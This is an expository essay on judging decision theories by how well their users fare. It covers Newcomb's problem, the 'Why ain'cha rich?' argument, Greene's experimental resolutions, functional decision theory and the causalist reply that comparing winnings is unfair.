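# Judging decision procedures by performance: when the measure stands in for an agent's terminal values

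## What it means to score a way of deciding

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values should affect its choices. Much of it concerns decision procedures, which are methods that take an agent's beliefs and values and yield a choice. "Work out the likely effects of each option and pick the best" is a decision procedure, and so is "do what my father would have done". Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which procedure a rational agent would use. A common argument for one procedure over another is that people who use the first end up better off than people who use the second.

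The argument depends on a measure of "better off". A performance metric is a quantity used to rank decision procedures by how well their users do. In the literature, it is usually money won in an imaginary game. This measure may not match what the agent cares about, even if it seems to.

### Values, utility and expected utility

An agent's terminal values are what the agent cares about for its own sake. Other things have instrumental value because they are means to something else. A woman saving for her daughter's operation values the money instrumentally, and if a hospital offered the operation free, she could spend her savings on something else without regret. Decision theorists mostly leave terminal values alone. Greene (2018) writes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that they study the rationality of instrumental aims, which is why the same theory can serve both a selfish agent and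 a moral one.

To compare risky options, theorists need numbers, which they derive from the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is then the probability of Cardiff at which you would be indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that sends you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If that probability is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Utility in this sense measures the strength of one agent's preferences. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the numbers cannot be compared between people. Two people may both assign Cardiff a utility of 1, even if one has always dreamed of going there and the other merely dislikes it less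 than the alternatives.

An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities are the agent's credences, or degrees of belief. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student must decide whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she has fun instead, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't.

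- Studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

She should study, even though, whether she passes or fails, she would rather have had the fun. The sum gives the right answer only because the probability of passing depends on whether she studies. The two leading theories of rational choice disagree mainly about what kind of dependence should count.

It also matters whether we are assessing an act, a policy or a decision procedure. An act is a single choice on a single occasion. A policy is a plan that assigns a choice to every situation the agent might meet. A decision procedure generates acts or policies from beliefs and values, and different procedures can generate the same act. For example, the student might study because she did the sum or because she copies her sister. In a parallel debate in ethics, the philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses global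 consequentialism, the view that acts, motives and decision procedures are all right or wrong by direct reference to their consequences. A global consequentialist can approve of an act but disapprove of the procedure that produced it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and the agent knows all this. Suppose also that the agent wants only money and values every dollar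 equally, so dollars can stand for utility.

If 100 one-boxers play this game, about 90 of them leave with $1,000,000 and 10 with nothing, an average of $900,000. If 100 two-boxers play, about 90 leave with $1,000 and 10 with $1,001,000, an average of $101,000. With these prizes, one-boxers come out ahead on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that is the best news, going by probabilities conditional on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act expected to have the best effects. Fusco (2023) sets their formulas side by side, and only the probability term differs. With A for an act, S for a state of the world and U for utility, and summing over the states:

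- EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)
- CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S conditional on doing A, and P(A > S) is the agent's credence that S would be true if the agent did A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* traces this version of CDT to a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978 and described the two quantities as an act's news value and its efficacy in attaining goals.

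The two formulas agree for the student because studying causes passing and is also evidence of it. In Newcomb's problem they give different results, since one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full but can't affect whether it is, because the predictor has already acted. A follower of CDT therefore uses the same credence that the box is full when evaluating either act, so two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, whatever that credence is.

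| Credence that the opaque box is full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The two group averages are in different rows of this table. A follower of EDT compares the $900,000 at the top left with the $101,000 at the bottom right, because the choice is evidence about which row is the true one. A follower of CDT compares only amounts in the same row.

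Each side has a simple argument that makes the other look foolish. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so you could follow the advice without looking at the signal. One-boxers answer that money was the only goal in the problem and that one-boxing is the strategy that gets it. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

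### Four choices behind a performance metric

The same game can be scored as "$900,000 against $101,000" or "$900,000 against $901,000", and the arithmetic is equally good in both cases, so neither pair of figures alone settles who does better. The blog essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* points out that any attempt to compare decision theories has to begin by explaining what it means for one of them to be better. In practice, the scorer must decide what varies, what stays fixed, what counts, and which cases to average over.

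Greene treats the question of what varies as a choice of independent variable, the thing a researcher changes in an experiment to see its effect on something else. In Newcomb's problem, if the researcher changes the act and controls for everything the act does not cause, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have otherwise. If the researcher changes the decision procedure instead, the prediction also changes, because an accurate predictor responds to how the agent makes choices. Users of a one-boxing procedure then average $900,000, and users of a two-boxing procedure average $101,000. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that, from a causal point of view, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which variable to change, and the rival formulas for expected utility are a distraction.

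Policies become important when the agent learns something before choosing. In the transparent version of the problem, the agent can see into both boxes. A policy specifies what the agent will choose if it sees the million and what it will choose if it sees an empty box, so there are four policies. Someone who scores acts considers only what happens after the agent has looked, while someone who scores policies can also give a policy credit for having led to the million being there.

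A scorer who has decided to vary acts must also decide what to hold fixed. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes EDT as picking the act with the best distribution over outcomes, and CDT as picking the act with the best distribution when things outside the agent's control are held fixed. The forum post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* uses the term "supposition rule" for a statement of what we suppose to be different, which parts of the world stay fixed, and which parts may change along with the supposition. The post adds a third rule, that of functional decision theory (FDT), under which the agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. A prediction of the agent's choice therefore changes with it, although the choice does not cause the prediction.

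A score can mislead if it lets everything else vary along with the choice. Schwarz's chapter gives a toy model of a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The chance of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstaining. Smokers then average −7 and abstainers −2, although by stipulation every smoker is better off for smoking. Ranking people by average outcome would put abstainers first, but the ranking would be useless as advice to anyone who already had the gene. Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic smoker has already noticed the craving, so the act of smoking gives no further evidence about the gene. If they are right, the two rates no longer describe that smoker's own credences and EDT does not forbid smoking, though the average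 outcomes still favor abstainers.

The score also depends on what is counted. Scorers like dollars because they can be added up across people, which utilities can't, but dollars can fail to track what an agent values. Suppose an agent must repay a $1,000 debt tonight and has no use for any further money. Two-boxing is certain to yield at least $1,000, while one in ten one-boxers leaves with nothing. If the score is the share of agents who can pay the debt, two-boxers get 100% and one-boxers get 90%. The boxes and the predictor are the same as before, but for this agent even EDT favours taking both boxes.

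Changing the set of cases can also reverse a ranking. EDT does well in the standard problem, but Greene notes that followers of both EDT and CDT tend to end up poor in a world of transparent Newcomb problems. In a more contrived example, a second benefactor, also right 90% of the time, gives $1,000,000 to anyone expected to two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone else. Two-boxers average $900,000 from this benefactor and one-boxers $100,000. Agents who meet the predictor and the benefactor equally often then average $500,500 per meeting if they two-box and $500,000 if they one-box. Skalse (2021) presents a general schema for building, against any decision theory, a problem that could be taken to show some other theory outperforming it. Skalse also considers a reply that would defeat the schema; the reply depends on when two decision problems count as equivalent. Unless some such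 reply works, no procedure ranks first on every set of cases, and the scorer has to defend the set they chose.

### When the score is a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures or pursues in place of what they value, and that can diverge from it. Exam marks are a proxy for learning. Dollars are a proxy for whatever the debtor cares about, but a bad one past the first thousand.

Writers on Newcomb's problem usually close that particular gap by stipulating that the agent wants only money. Other gaps stay open. An agent who wants money wants it for herself, in the situation she is actually in. The mean winnings of everyone who shares her decision procedure, across a list of problems that a theorist drew up, is not something she would ordinarily want for its own sake. It may be good evidence of what she will get, and then it is a useful proxy. It may also be poor evidence, because the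 list doesn't resemble her life or because the winners owed their luck to something she can't now affect. So the question is whether ranking decision procedures by such a number replaces what the agent values with something else. Writers in decision theory and AI alignment have defended five positions that bear on it:

- Decision procedures should stand or fall by the results that their users get, which is the idea behind what Greene calls success-first decision theories.
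- Comparing winnings is unfair, because Newcomb's problem, in a causalist reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.
- Every metric already contains a decision theory, since anyone who decides what varies and what stays fixed has taken a side between CDT, EDT and their rivals.
- Performance is only a proxy, and Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that pursuing "winning" can put a foreign objective in the place of an agent's terminal goals.
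- Choosing well and designing a good chooser are separate questions, so that it can be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer ahead of time and still irrational to leave the $1,000 behind.

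## The view that decision procedures should be judged by results

Some philosophers and AI researchers think decision theory should start from the question of how well a decision procedure's users get what they want. In their view, the best procedure is the one whose users do best, once we set aside luck, false beliefs and differences in ability.

### The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument

The best-known argument of this kind takes its name from a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer who pictured the richer one-boxers taunting him with the question. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend the argument as a challenge to CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

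1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore does foreseeably better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone facing Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Step 1 is the arithmetic that gave $900,000 against $101,000. Step 2 adds that the agent can do the arithmetic too, which rules out luck. A lottery winner ends up richer than a neighbor who kept her dollar, but nobody could have predicted the win, so it isn't a reason to buy tickets. In the essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor has already played 100 times and been right every time, so a newcomer can infer the likely result from that record.

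Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. To reach that conclusion from step 4, they need the further principle that a rational agent does not choose what she can foresee will do worse on average. Causal decision theorists accept the arithmetic but reject the principle, because they think one-boxers did better as a result of better opportunities, not better judgment.

The word "foreseeably" also needs care. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a bet on which followers of EDT seem to do predictably badly, and Schwarz describes it in *Why ain'cha rich?*. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If you hear that you will win, the Red Sox bet pays more, and if you hear that you will lose, it loses less, so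 a follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox either way. A follower of CDT bets on the Yankees. Over many games, those who bet on the Yankees gain an average of 70 cents per bet, and those who bet on the Red Sox lose an average of 70 cents.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. According to Schwarz, Ahmed's later book counts a return as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. On this reading, someone who has just heard that she will win her bet can foresee more money from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz objects that this reading makes EDT a premise of the argument for EDT.

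Weatherson built a case that does not depend on differences in evidence. A player called Chooser sees how a fair coin lands, then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon hears the announcement and tries to guess how the coin landed. The demon has not seen the coin, but it has predicted Chooser's strategy almost perfectly. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
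|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up. Suppose the coin lands tails and Chooser follows EDT. If she announces Down, the demon has almost certainly predicted that and will guess tails, so she will get 44. If she announces Up, the demon has almost certainly predicted Up for both results, so it learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, and she can expect 34. She therefore announces Down. But this strategy also reveals the result to the demon when the coin lands heads, where she gets only 40, so she averages 42. Followers of a causal theory developed by J. Dmitri Gallow compare how each announcement would do under both possible predictions, and they announce Up every time. The demon then has to guess at random, and they average 127.

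Weatherson does not think this refutes EDT, since Gallow's followers still do worse than EDT's in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson concludes instead that defenders of EDT cannot coherently use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Oddly, the ranking also depends on the 400, a number that neither theory takes into account after tails, which is the only point where their followers choose differently. If that number were anything below 60, the follower of EDT would have the higher average again.

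Someone who cares more about results than about EDT can accept all of this. Greene concedes at the outset that one-boxers getting rich does not vindicate EDT, because EDT does not have the same success in other problems. On this view, the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument lacks a proper method of comparison.

### Decision theory as a drug trial

Greene compares the decision theorist to both an engineer who invents decision procedures and a scientist who tests them. A research pharmacist varies the drug, observes the disease, and controls for anything else that might affect recovery. Nobody expects the pharmacist to derive the right drug from axioms about what drugs should be like. The decision theorist tests procedures with thought experiments, so she deduces the outcomes from the description of the problem instead of observing them, but Greene thinks the logic is the same.

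The economist Thomas Schelling had already judged decision rules by their results in game theory. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room gave the same answer. Both matching outcomes are equally good, so the textbook advice was to pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better than that. Schelling inferred that a rule that reliably beats chance is rational, even if nobody can derive it from first principles.

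One argument for this approach starts from a case where nobody disputes the right answer. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) imagines a gambler who agrees that a certain bet maximizes expected utility and asks why that is a reason to make it. Greene is not convinced by the replies that refusing would be incoherent or that expected utility theory rests on intuitive axioms. A better reply is that people who bet this way tend to win more in the long run, provided the game is as they believe it to be. If results are what justify expected utility theory in gambling, it would be strange to ignore them when choosing between versions of the theory.

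The proviso about the gambler's beliefs points to a difficulty. Most decision theorists hold that what an agent ought to do depends on what she believes, while her winnings depend on what is true. Nozick's original description of Newcomb's problem mentions only the agent's enormous confidence in the predictor. If the predictor is a fraud, nothing follows about who gets rich. Greene deals with this by constructing what he calls an "experimental resolution" of the problem:

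1. Describe the agent's epistemic perspective, including her credences and her beliefs about what causes what, in as much detail as the case needs.
2. Specify a situation that matches those beliefs, so that the agent's errors and limitations cannot affect the result.
3. Deduce the average outcomes in that situation for different decisions, or for different kinds of decision maker.

For an agent who is 90% confident in the predictor, we stipulate that the predictor is right 90% of the time and then calculate the results. Greene points out that philosophers who say "one-boxers tend to be richer" have been doing this without saying so.

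He puts three conditions on a suitable resolution. One is that the agent's beliefs must be accurate, because we do not blame a flu treatment for not helping patients who only think they have flu. Another is that the agent must have unlimited computation. A researcher interested in real agents can drop this condition, specify a set of problems, a level of ability and a time limit, and ask which procedure then has the best weighted average, but that is a different test and may favour a different procedure.

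Finally, the payoffs must not refer to the agent's decision theory, a condition that Greene calls theory-extensionality. If a demon kills everyone who uses CDT, their deaths are not evidence about how good CDT is, just as a drug does not look bad because somebody poisoned all the patients who took it. Newcomb's problem meets the condition because the predictor pays anyone it expects to one-box, whether they follow EDT or act out of habit or superstition.

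None of this settles whether a trial should vary acts or procedures. Greene's reason for varying procedures is a view about what rationality is for. Suppose we give two groups the same goals and abilities, make their beliefs accurate and average out their luck. If one group still does worse because of how its members decide, it seems odd to call that group the rational one. Greene allows that someone who cares only about the efficacy of acts can reject this conclusion. Such a person should then accept that rational agents end up worse off, and should not excuse that result by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality.

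### The trial applied to three problems

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing wins the trial of acts and one-boxing wins the trial of procedures. The second result depends on an assumption that *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes explicit by treating the agent's decision theory as a variable that an experimenter sets. Let p be the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing when the experimenter gives the agent a one-boxing procedure, and q the same probability when she gives the agent a two-boxing procedure. The expected winnings are:

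- One-boxing procedure: $1,000,000 × p
- Two-boxing procedure: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

The one-boxing procedure wins if p exceeds q by more than 0.001. If the predictor studies how the agent decides, p might be 0.9 and q 0.1, which easily meets this condition. But if the predictor relies on the agent's upbringing, which happens to correlate with how people choose, changing the agent's procedure would not change the prediction. Then p would equal q, and two-boxers would win by $1,000. Greene accepts this consequence. He says that if the predictor acted before the agent was born, a trial in which one-boxing is credited with the million measures whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's own decision making.

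In the transparent version, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the predictor fills the large box if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent whose procedure is to leave the $1,000 when the million is there and take it otherwise sees the million in nine games out of ten and averages $900,100. An agent who always takes both boxes sees the million in one game out of ten and averages $101,000.

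A trial of acts gives the opposite verdict, because an agent who can see the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. EDT now gives the same answer as CDT, because once the agent knows what is in the boxes, her choice is no longer evidence about it.

Greene argues that the transparent version, though it sounds contrived, is the common form of the problem. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you home if she expects you to pay her $1,000 when you get there. You cannot bind yourself to pay, and once you are home, paying gains you nothing. If the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to you and the driver is right 90% of the time, agents who would pay average $899,100 and agents who would not pay average $100,000. Counting the $1,000 that the hitchhiker has at the start raises these to $900,100 and $101,000, the same as with the transparent boxes.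 Greene adds tenure decisions, parole hearings and security clearances, in which someone grants a large reward based on a guess about later behavior. With stakes like the hitchhiker's, the guess has to be right only slightly more than half the time for agents who would pay to do better on average.

The smoking lesion problem replaces the gene in the tobacco companies' story with a lesion, and it tests whether the method rewards mere correlation. To match the stakes in Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent called Susan values smoking at $1,000 and freedom from cancer at $1,000,000. Half the population has the lesion, and they all get cancer while nobody else does. Among people with the lesion, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. In a survey, smokers would average $101,000 and abstainers $900,000, the same figures as for two-boxers and one-boxers.

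In a trial of procedures, by contrast, people whose procedure recommends smoking do better. They average $501,000, while people whose procedure recommends abstaining average $500,000. Susan believes that neither her choice nor her decision procedure affects the lesion, so in the experimental resolution chance gives it to half of each group. Greene concludes, without needing to appeal to intuition, that abstaining is irrational because it prevents the pleasure of smoking but not cancer.

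*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defense of CDT, considers a lesion that causes cancer and also affects which decision rule a person uses. Even a survey of procedures could then mislead, since the users of one rule might have more cancer even though the rule doesn't cause it. An experimenter who assigned the rules would remove the lesion's influence on who uses which rule. The claim that "users of this procedure do better" therefore supports a procedure only if it describes what would happen to people who were given the procedure, not just what has happened to those who already use it.

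| Problem | Vary acts, hold fixed what they do not cause | Vary acts, hold fixed only what they are not evidence about | Vary procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Transparent version | Two-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, unless the craving already reveals the lesion | Smoke |

The left column gives CDT's recommendations and the middle column gives EDT's. No version of expected utility discussed so far produces the right-hand column, so supporters of the results view have had to look for a procedure that does.

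### Gauthier's plans and McClennen's resolutions

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier made an early attempt to judge decision procedures by their results. He was thinking about cooperation, as in this example adapted from David Hume. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we will each do better if we harvest together. You will help me if you expect me to help you in return. But once my crops are in, helping you takes work and gains me nothing. If you can predict this, you will stay at home and I will harvest alone.

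Gauthier's solution, as Greene restates it, is that if following a plan that includes a later act maximizes expected utility at some time, the agent should perform that act when the time comes. Before you decide whether to help me, my best plan is one on which I return the favor, so I should return it. Similarly, the best plan before the predictor acts is to one-box.

Greene objects that Gauthier does not specify the time from which to assess the plan. The best plan is to one-box if it is assessed before the prediction and to two-box if it is assessed afterward, in which case Gauthier's rule gives the same advice as CDT. Unless that time is specified, the rule does not give a definite answer to the problem it was meant to solve.

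Gauthier later retreated, holding in a 1993 paper that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Under this rule, it is rational to return a neighbor's help but not to carry out a costly threat that has failed to deter anyone. Greene replies that the revised rule also fails in cases that involve no threat. Suppose the predictor predicts whether you would refuse the $1,000 even if you found the large box empty. If it expects you to refuse, it tosses a coin and puts in the million on heads. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an agent who always refuses averages $450,000. A follower of Gauthier's revised rule would take the $1,000 on finding the box empty, since refusing it would leave her worse off than if she had never planned to refuse. The predictor usually foresees this and does not toss the coin, so she averages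 $50,950.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) does specify which date counts, the date when the agent resolves to follow a plan. McClennen's "resolute chooser" notices that a plan is the best one available, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution. A resolute chooser who hears about the predictor in advance will resolve to one-box, and will one-box when the time comes.

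In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, however, the agent learns about the predictor only when the boxes are in front of her, after the prediction has been made. She has made no resolution, so McClennen's theory tells her to take both boxes. Greene sees this as a general weakness of theories that require an actual commitment, because their followers miss out whenever nobody warns them. He then considers theories based on hypothetical commitments, including one by Christopher Meacham on which agents act as they would have bound themselves to act. He suggests that FDT might avoid the remaining problems.

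### Functional decision theory and the utility its users get

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, rank theories by "utility achieved", which they define as the utility we expect agents to attain on average if they face a dilemma repeatedly. They imagine an agent who will face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion. With the figures above, the totals are:

| Procedure | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
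|---|---|---|---|
| CDT (two-box, smoke) | $101,000 | $501,000 | $602,000 |
| EDT (one-box, abstain) | $900,000 | $500,000 | $1,400,000 |
| FDT (one-box, smoke) | $900,000 | $501,000 | $1,401,000 |

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently one-box and smoke, because in both problems something her act cannot affect has already determined whether she gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by imagining that a follower of CDT is offered the chance to bind herself to one-box before the predictor acts, and to bind herself to abstain from smoking before the cancer develops. She would eagerly accept the first offer and refuse the second, so the two problems differ by her own standards.

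The difference, they argue, is that a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. Two working calculators will give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. In the same way, an accurate prediction matches the agent's choice because the predictor has in effect worked through the same reasoning. An agent using FDT therefore lets the prediction vary with her procedure's output but holds fixed the lesion, which does not depend on that output. They acknowledge a gap in the theory. A given procedure has only one possible output for a given input, so to consider any other output the agent has to reason about something logically impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that.

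The argument from results is stronger where FDT beats both rivals by a wide margin. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay the driver once they are home, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert, and they usually find the large transparent box empty. Followers of FDT pay the driver and leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that agents would bind themselves to this behavior if they could, and that without it an agent might pay to avoid learning what is in the large box. They say that both arguments get their force from utility. They also imagine a parent who is glad to hear that her daughter follows FDT, because the daughter will get more of what she wants from life. If some other theory of rationality were correct, the parent would have to hope that her daughter never read about it.

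Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, want a decision theory that could guide the design of advanced AI systems. They describe an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and who can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains all this. An agent using EDT pays, since paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Because it would pay, it is blackmailed whenever there is no scandal, which has a 99.6% chance.

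- An agent that pays loses $100 million with probability 99.6% and $150 million with probability 0.4%, an expected loss of $100.2 million.
- An agent that refuses loses $150 million with probability 0.4%, an expected loss of $0.6 million.

The defense of EDT based on the smoker's craving does not help this agent. Soares and Fallenstein also describe blackmailers who exploit followers of CDT by threatening them only when sure that the victim will expect to lose less by giving in.

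Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case in which this view leads to an uncomfortable conclusion. A blackmailer has a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000, and he starts it only if he predicts that the victim would pay. Suppose he wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent who refuses loses $900 on average, and an agent who pays loses $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses. She refuses even after she has been blackmailed, when she knows that the blackmailer has made the rare mistake and that refusing will cost her the full million. If mistakes were more common than one in a thousand, she would pay. A supporter of the results view has to be willing to defend her decision to refuse, which gives the best average utility across the situations she might have been in but is very bad in the situation she is in.

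### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win every possible game, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT. They restrict their claim to problems they call fair, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that dilemma. They contrast these with a problem in which a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor pays anyone who is predictably disposed to take one box, whatever procedure they follow.

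Greene's ban on payoffs that refer to the agent's theory serves much the same purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they have not found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they do not have a formal definition of fairness either. Their own example shows why fairness is hard to define. A game punishes anyone who acts as a certain machine does, and the machine is an exact copy of an FDT agent called Fiona. The penalty depends only on behavior, yet Fiona always loses, and agents who use other procedures may win. The game seems unfair to Fiona, and it seems that we should compare her result with a rival's result in a game against a copy of the rival. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know how to make this adjustment in a principled and general way.

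The gap is serious for their argument. The claim that FDT does best in all fair problems is impressive only if we can identify the fair problems without first checking whether FDT does well in them.

### Whether the test replaces the agent's ends

Greene's earlier work offers an answer to Clifton and DiGiovanni's charge of a foreign objective. He argues that decision theory studies only instrumental aims, so saying which states of the world are better is not the decision theorist's job, just as defining disease and cure is not the pharmacist's. The experiment takes its values from elsewhere and measures how well an act or procedure serves them.

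Money is then only a convenient unit. Yudkowsky and Soares state that their dollars represent the subjective utility of outcomes, and Greene shows that the problem remains when the agent's aims change. Suppose a utilitarian can have $1,000 donated to an effective charity, and the predictor has already given the same charity $1,000,000 if it predicted that she would decline. If the predictor is 90% accurate, utilitarians who decline raise an average of $900,000 for the charity and those who accept raise $101,000, though both groups are unselfish and want the same thing.

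This answers the crudest form of the charge, that the results view tells agents to care about getting rich. It does not show that comparing how procedures perform is the right way to measure how well an aim is served. The utilitarian who accepts the $1,000 can say that, whatever the predictor has already done, this charity is $1,000 better off because of her. She aimed to help the charity, not to belong to the group with the best average. Greene's answer to her is the earlier idea that rationality should not be a hindrance, so his case cannot rest solely on decision theory's neutrality about ends.

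Greene leaves open whether any decision theory does best in every appropriate experimental resolution, and he suspects that none does. He claims that the rational act is always the one recommended by a theory that does best within the resolution being studied, and which theory that is may change from one resolution to another. Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful, since they think a single general-purpose theory might match or beat all its rivals once someone has worked out what fairness is. On Greene's view, a person who wants to know how to decide needs to know which problems she is likely to face, because a procedure that does best in a world full of predictors may have no advantage in hers.

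## The view that comparing winnings is unfair

Causal decision theorists agree that one-boxers leave with more money, but they deny that this counts against two-boxing, because the predictor put more money in front of the one-boxers to begin with. About 90 of every 100 one-boxers are choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while about 90 of every 100 two-boxers are choosing between $1,000 and nothing. On this view, the two-boxers did as well as they could with the boxes they had, and every one-boxer passed up an extra $1,000.

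### Unequal opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, credits this reply to Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper and reports that Lewis and the philosopher James Joyce endorsed it. In Lewis's phrase, the irrational choice is "richly pre-rewarded". Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls the reply the opportunity defense and cites Joyce for the claim that two-boxers who left with $1,000 never had an opportunity to make more.

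Schwarz compares the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument to telling people to fly First Class because everyone in First Class is rich. He also imagines hosting a dinner where guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. CDT's supporters would eat better, but nobody would take that as evidence for CDT. But Greene's trial excludes the dinner because the menu depends on each guest's theory. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will choose, so the causalist needs an example in which the rewards don't depend on anyone's theory.

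Wells describes a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes and prizes are those of Newcomb's problem, but the opaque box holds the million if an observer judged yesterday that the player has blue eyes. Each month, Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes and usually gets $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes and usually gets $1,000. If blue-eyed people tended to one-box, one-boxers would come out far ahead in a survey. Yet even a follower of EDT would take both boxes, because players know the color of their own eyes.

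Wells thinks the same explanation covers Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans brains and fills the box for people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have. Then one-boxers get the million because of that property, just as Blue gets her winnings because of her blue eyes. A one-boxer will notice that Blue knew her eye color before she chose, whereas the player in Newcomb's problem can only infer whether she has the neural property from her own choice. The original dispute between followers of CDT and EDT is about whether that difference matters.

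Ahmed attacks the claim that two-boxers lacked an opportunity. He begins with a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the free will debate. Jones is about to vote, and Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects a pattern that always precedes a decision to vote for McCain, Black will step in and make Jones vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, so Black does nothing. Philosophers who use such examples typically say Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

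Ahmed then changes the prizes. Jones can press a button marked O, which pays $1,000, or a button marked M, which pays nothing by itself. If the chip detects the pattern that always precedes a decision to press M, Black arranges for both buttons to pay an extra $1,000,000. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. Jones could have pressed M, and Black had made sure that nobody could press M without getting the million, just as he had made sure that nobody could vote for McCain. Ahmed concludes that Jones did have an opportunity to get the million. The argument works only against people who accept the usual reading of Frankfurt's examples, so a two-boxer can reject it by saying that Jones could have voted for McCain.

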